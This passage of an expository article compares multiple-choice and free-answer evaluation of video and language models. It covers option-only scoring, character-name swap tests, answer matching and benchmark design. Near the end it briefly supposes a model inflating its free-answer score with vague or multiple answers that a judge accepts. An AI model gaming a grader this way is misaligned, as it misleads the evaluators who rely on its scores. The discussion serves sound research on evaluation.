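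Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free answers if the model reasons only before it sees the options. This is easy to enforce for a model that can choose a letter immediately, but a reasoning model starts thinking again when the options appear, and can then eliminate some or look for cues. The agents in option-delayed replay can do the same.

Harder distractors did not reliably prevent models from scoring above chance on the options alone. The researchers compared MMLU, which has four options per question, with MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten, and gave the models only the options. After correction for chance, most models did worse on MMLU-Pro, but nearly all the models without extended reasoning still scored about 5% to 10%, and two of them did better than on MMLU. Reasoning models generally scored higher.

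The options in image benchmarks contain cues too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a small model, after training, scored 51% on MMMU-Pro's ten-option items with both the image and the question withheld. This figure may be too high because the researchers combined the benchmark's two versions, which contain the same items, and split the test set at random for benchmarks without training data. About half the test items would then also have appeared in the training half, and a model that had memorised those answers could reach 50% without learning any cue that works on other items.

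### Watching the video but ignoring the name

Replay and blind tests can show when a model used the options and whether the video raised its score, but not whether the model looked for what the question asked about. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with InfiniBench questions about television episodes. Each question asks in what order a named character changes outfits and has five options, so chance accuracy is 20%.

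On 129 questions about *The Big Bang Theory*, the open model InternVL2-8B scored 38.0% with frames from the episode and 18.6% with black frames. By the usual standard, this drop shows that answering the questions requires the video and that the model uses it.

The researchers then replaced the name in the question with that of another main character and left the video and options unchanged. The two characters usually wear different clothes, so the answer should usually change. InternVL2 changed its answer in only 26.6% of cases. Across three open models and three shows, the figure ranged from 4% to 31%. InternVL2 changed its answer after 40.0% of the swaps between a man and a woman but only 11.9% of those within a gender, so it seems to have used little from the name beyond the character's gender.

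Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B 32 frames instead of 16 raised its accuracy from 37.2% to 46.0%, but the share of its answers that changed with the name fell only from 30.6% to 28.2%.

Keeping the same answer isn't always an error in this test, because the new character's outfits may not be among the options. But the questions include an "I don't know" option, which a model that took the new character into account could have chosen. Position bias also lowers the figures. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B chose A about 70% of the time, whichever character the question named.

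The three open models scored 18 to 25 points lower when they described the outfits freely than on multiple choice, and none of their 151 free answers was fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 61.2% to 49.0%. As in the six-benchmark audit, the drop has more than one cause. The options already describe the clothes, so multiple choice mainly tests their order, while a free answer must give both the clothes and the order. The free-answer scores also cover only about 50 questions per model, and the researchers compared the judge's grades with one person's on 20 answers.

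### Answer matching

Some of the problems with free answers arise because the judge is asked to do too much. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak and colleagues) gives the judge a narrower task. One model answers the question without seeing options, and a second model decides only whether that answer means the same as a reference answer.

They measured how well this agrees with correct marking, using a statistic called Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On difficult mathematics questions, where a program can check free answers reliably, the results were:

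| Way of marking | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3, comparing with a reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, comparing with a reference answer | 0.97 |

Because the figure for multiple choice is low, a model's success with the options is only weak evidence that it could produce the answer itself. In most of the disagreements, the model got the item right only with the options. A small model given the reference answer also graded far better than a large one without it.

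Mathematical answers are easy to compare. To test how well models judge answers in ordinary language, people marked responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models' marks agreed with the human marks about as well as the human markers agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed how several models ranked and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points.

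The judges in the audit by Piercy and colleagues also had reference answers, but their scores for the same answers differed by up to 11.9 points. One likely reason is the choice of questions. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions, keeping only those that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options. Piercy and colleagues kept nearly all of theirs, including items like the one about the drummers. Their judges also had to rate partial answers on a long scale, where small differences in strictness determine which answers reach 80.

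The good results for answer matching don't automatically carry over to LVBench. Using the method there would first require removing or rewriting the vague questions, and the remaining ones might be easier or cover different skills. Filtering the text benchmarks shifted their mix of questions towards science and mathematics.

### Whether to keep multiple choice

The best argument against multiple choice is that people rarely ask models multiple-choice questions. A security guard who asks what happened at a gate, for example, doesn't list four possible events. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which only 7.2% of the requests in a collection of real chatbot conversations resembled multiple-choice questions.

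The format can also change which system scores higher. On LVBench, Active Video Perception beat Deep Video Discovery by 2.6 points on multiple choice. With free answers, Active Video Perception was behind by 3.6 points according to one judge and 7.1 according to the other. It may have gathered worse evidence and used the options to compensate, or it may just write answers in a way that the judges score lower.

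That uncertainty is also an argument for keeping the options. A multiple-choice score doesn't depend on how a judge rates the answer, as the free-answer scores on MM-Vet did. The options also show the model how detailed an answer should be, so many questions that would be too vague without them can still be used. Cost is a weaker reason to keep them than it used to be, since Chandak and colleagues found answer matching no more expensive because models wrote longer responses when they had options.

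A model might also inflate its score on free answers by giving a vague answer, or several answers at once, that the judge accepts. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside the free-answer scores, so that a model that does well only with the judge raises suspicion.

Balepur and colleagues argue that methods from educational testing can fix many of the format's flaws. But a model's success from the options alone is a poor guide to which items need fixing. In Balepur and colleagues' *BenchMarker* audit, models scored much higher on the items they could answer from the options alone, but slightly lower than elsewhere on the items where they seemed to use an actual shortcut. Deleting every item that a model can answer from its options would therefore remove many easy but sound questions.

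Some newer video benchmarks combine formats. *LongVQUBench* (2026), a benchmark of picture quality in long videos, uses multiple-choice questions for recognising and locating faults and open-ended questions for explaining them. *AgentVidBench* (2026) has 25 distractors per question, which lowers the chance level to 3.8%, and it uses milestones to check an agent's steps as well as its answer.

Free-answer scores also need to be compared with a human free-answer score, and LVBench's 94.4% is a multiple-choice score. The annotators who relabelled LVBench wrote free answers before they saw the key, and the same two judges could mark those answers. If only 75% of the answers passed, Gemini's 63.8% would be much closer to human performance than it looks.
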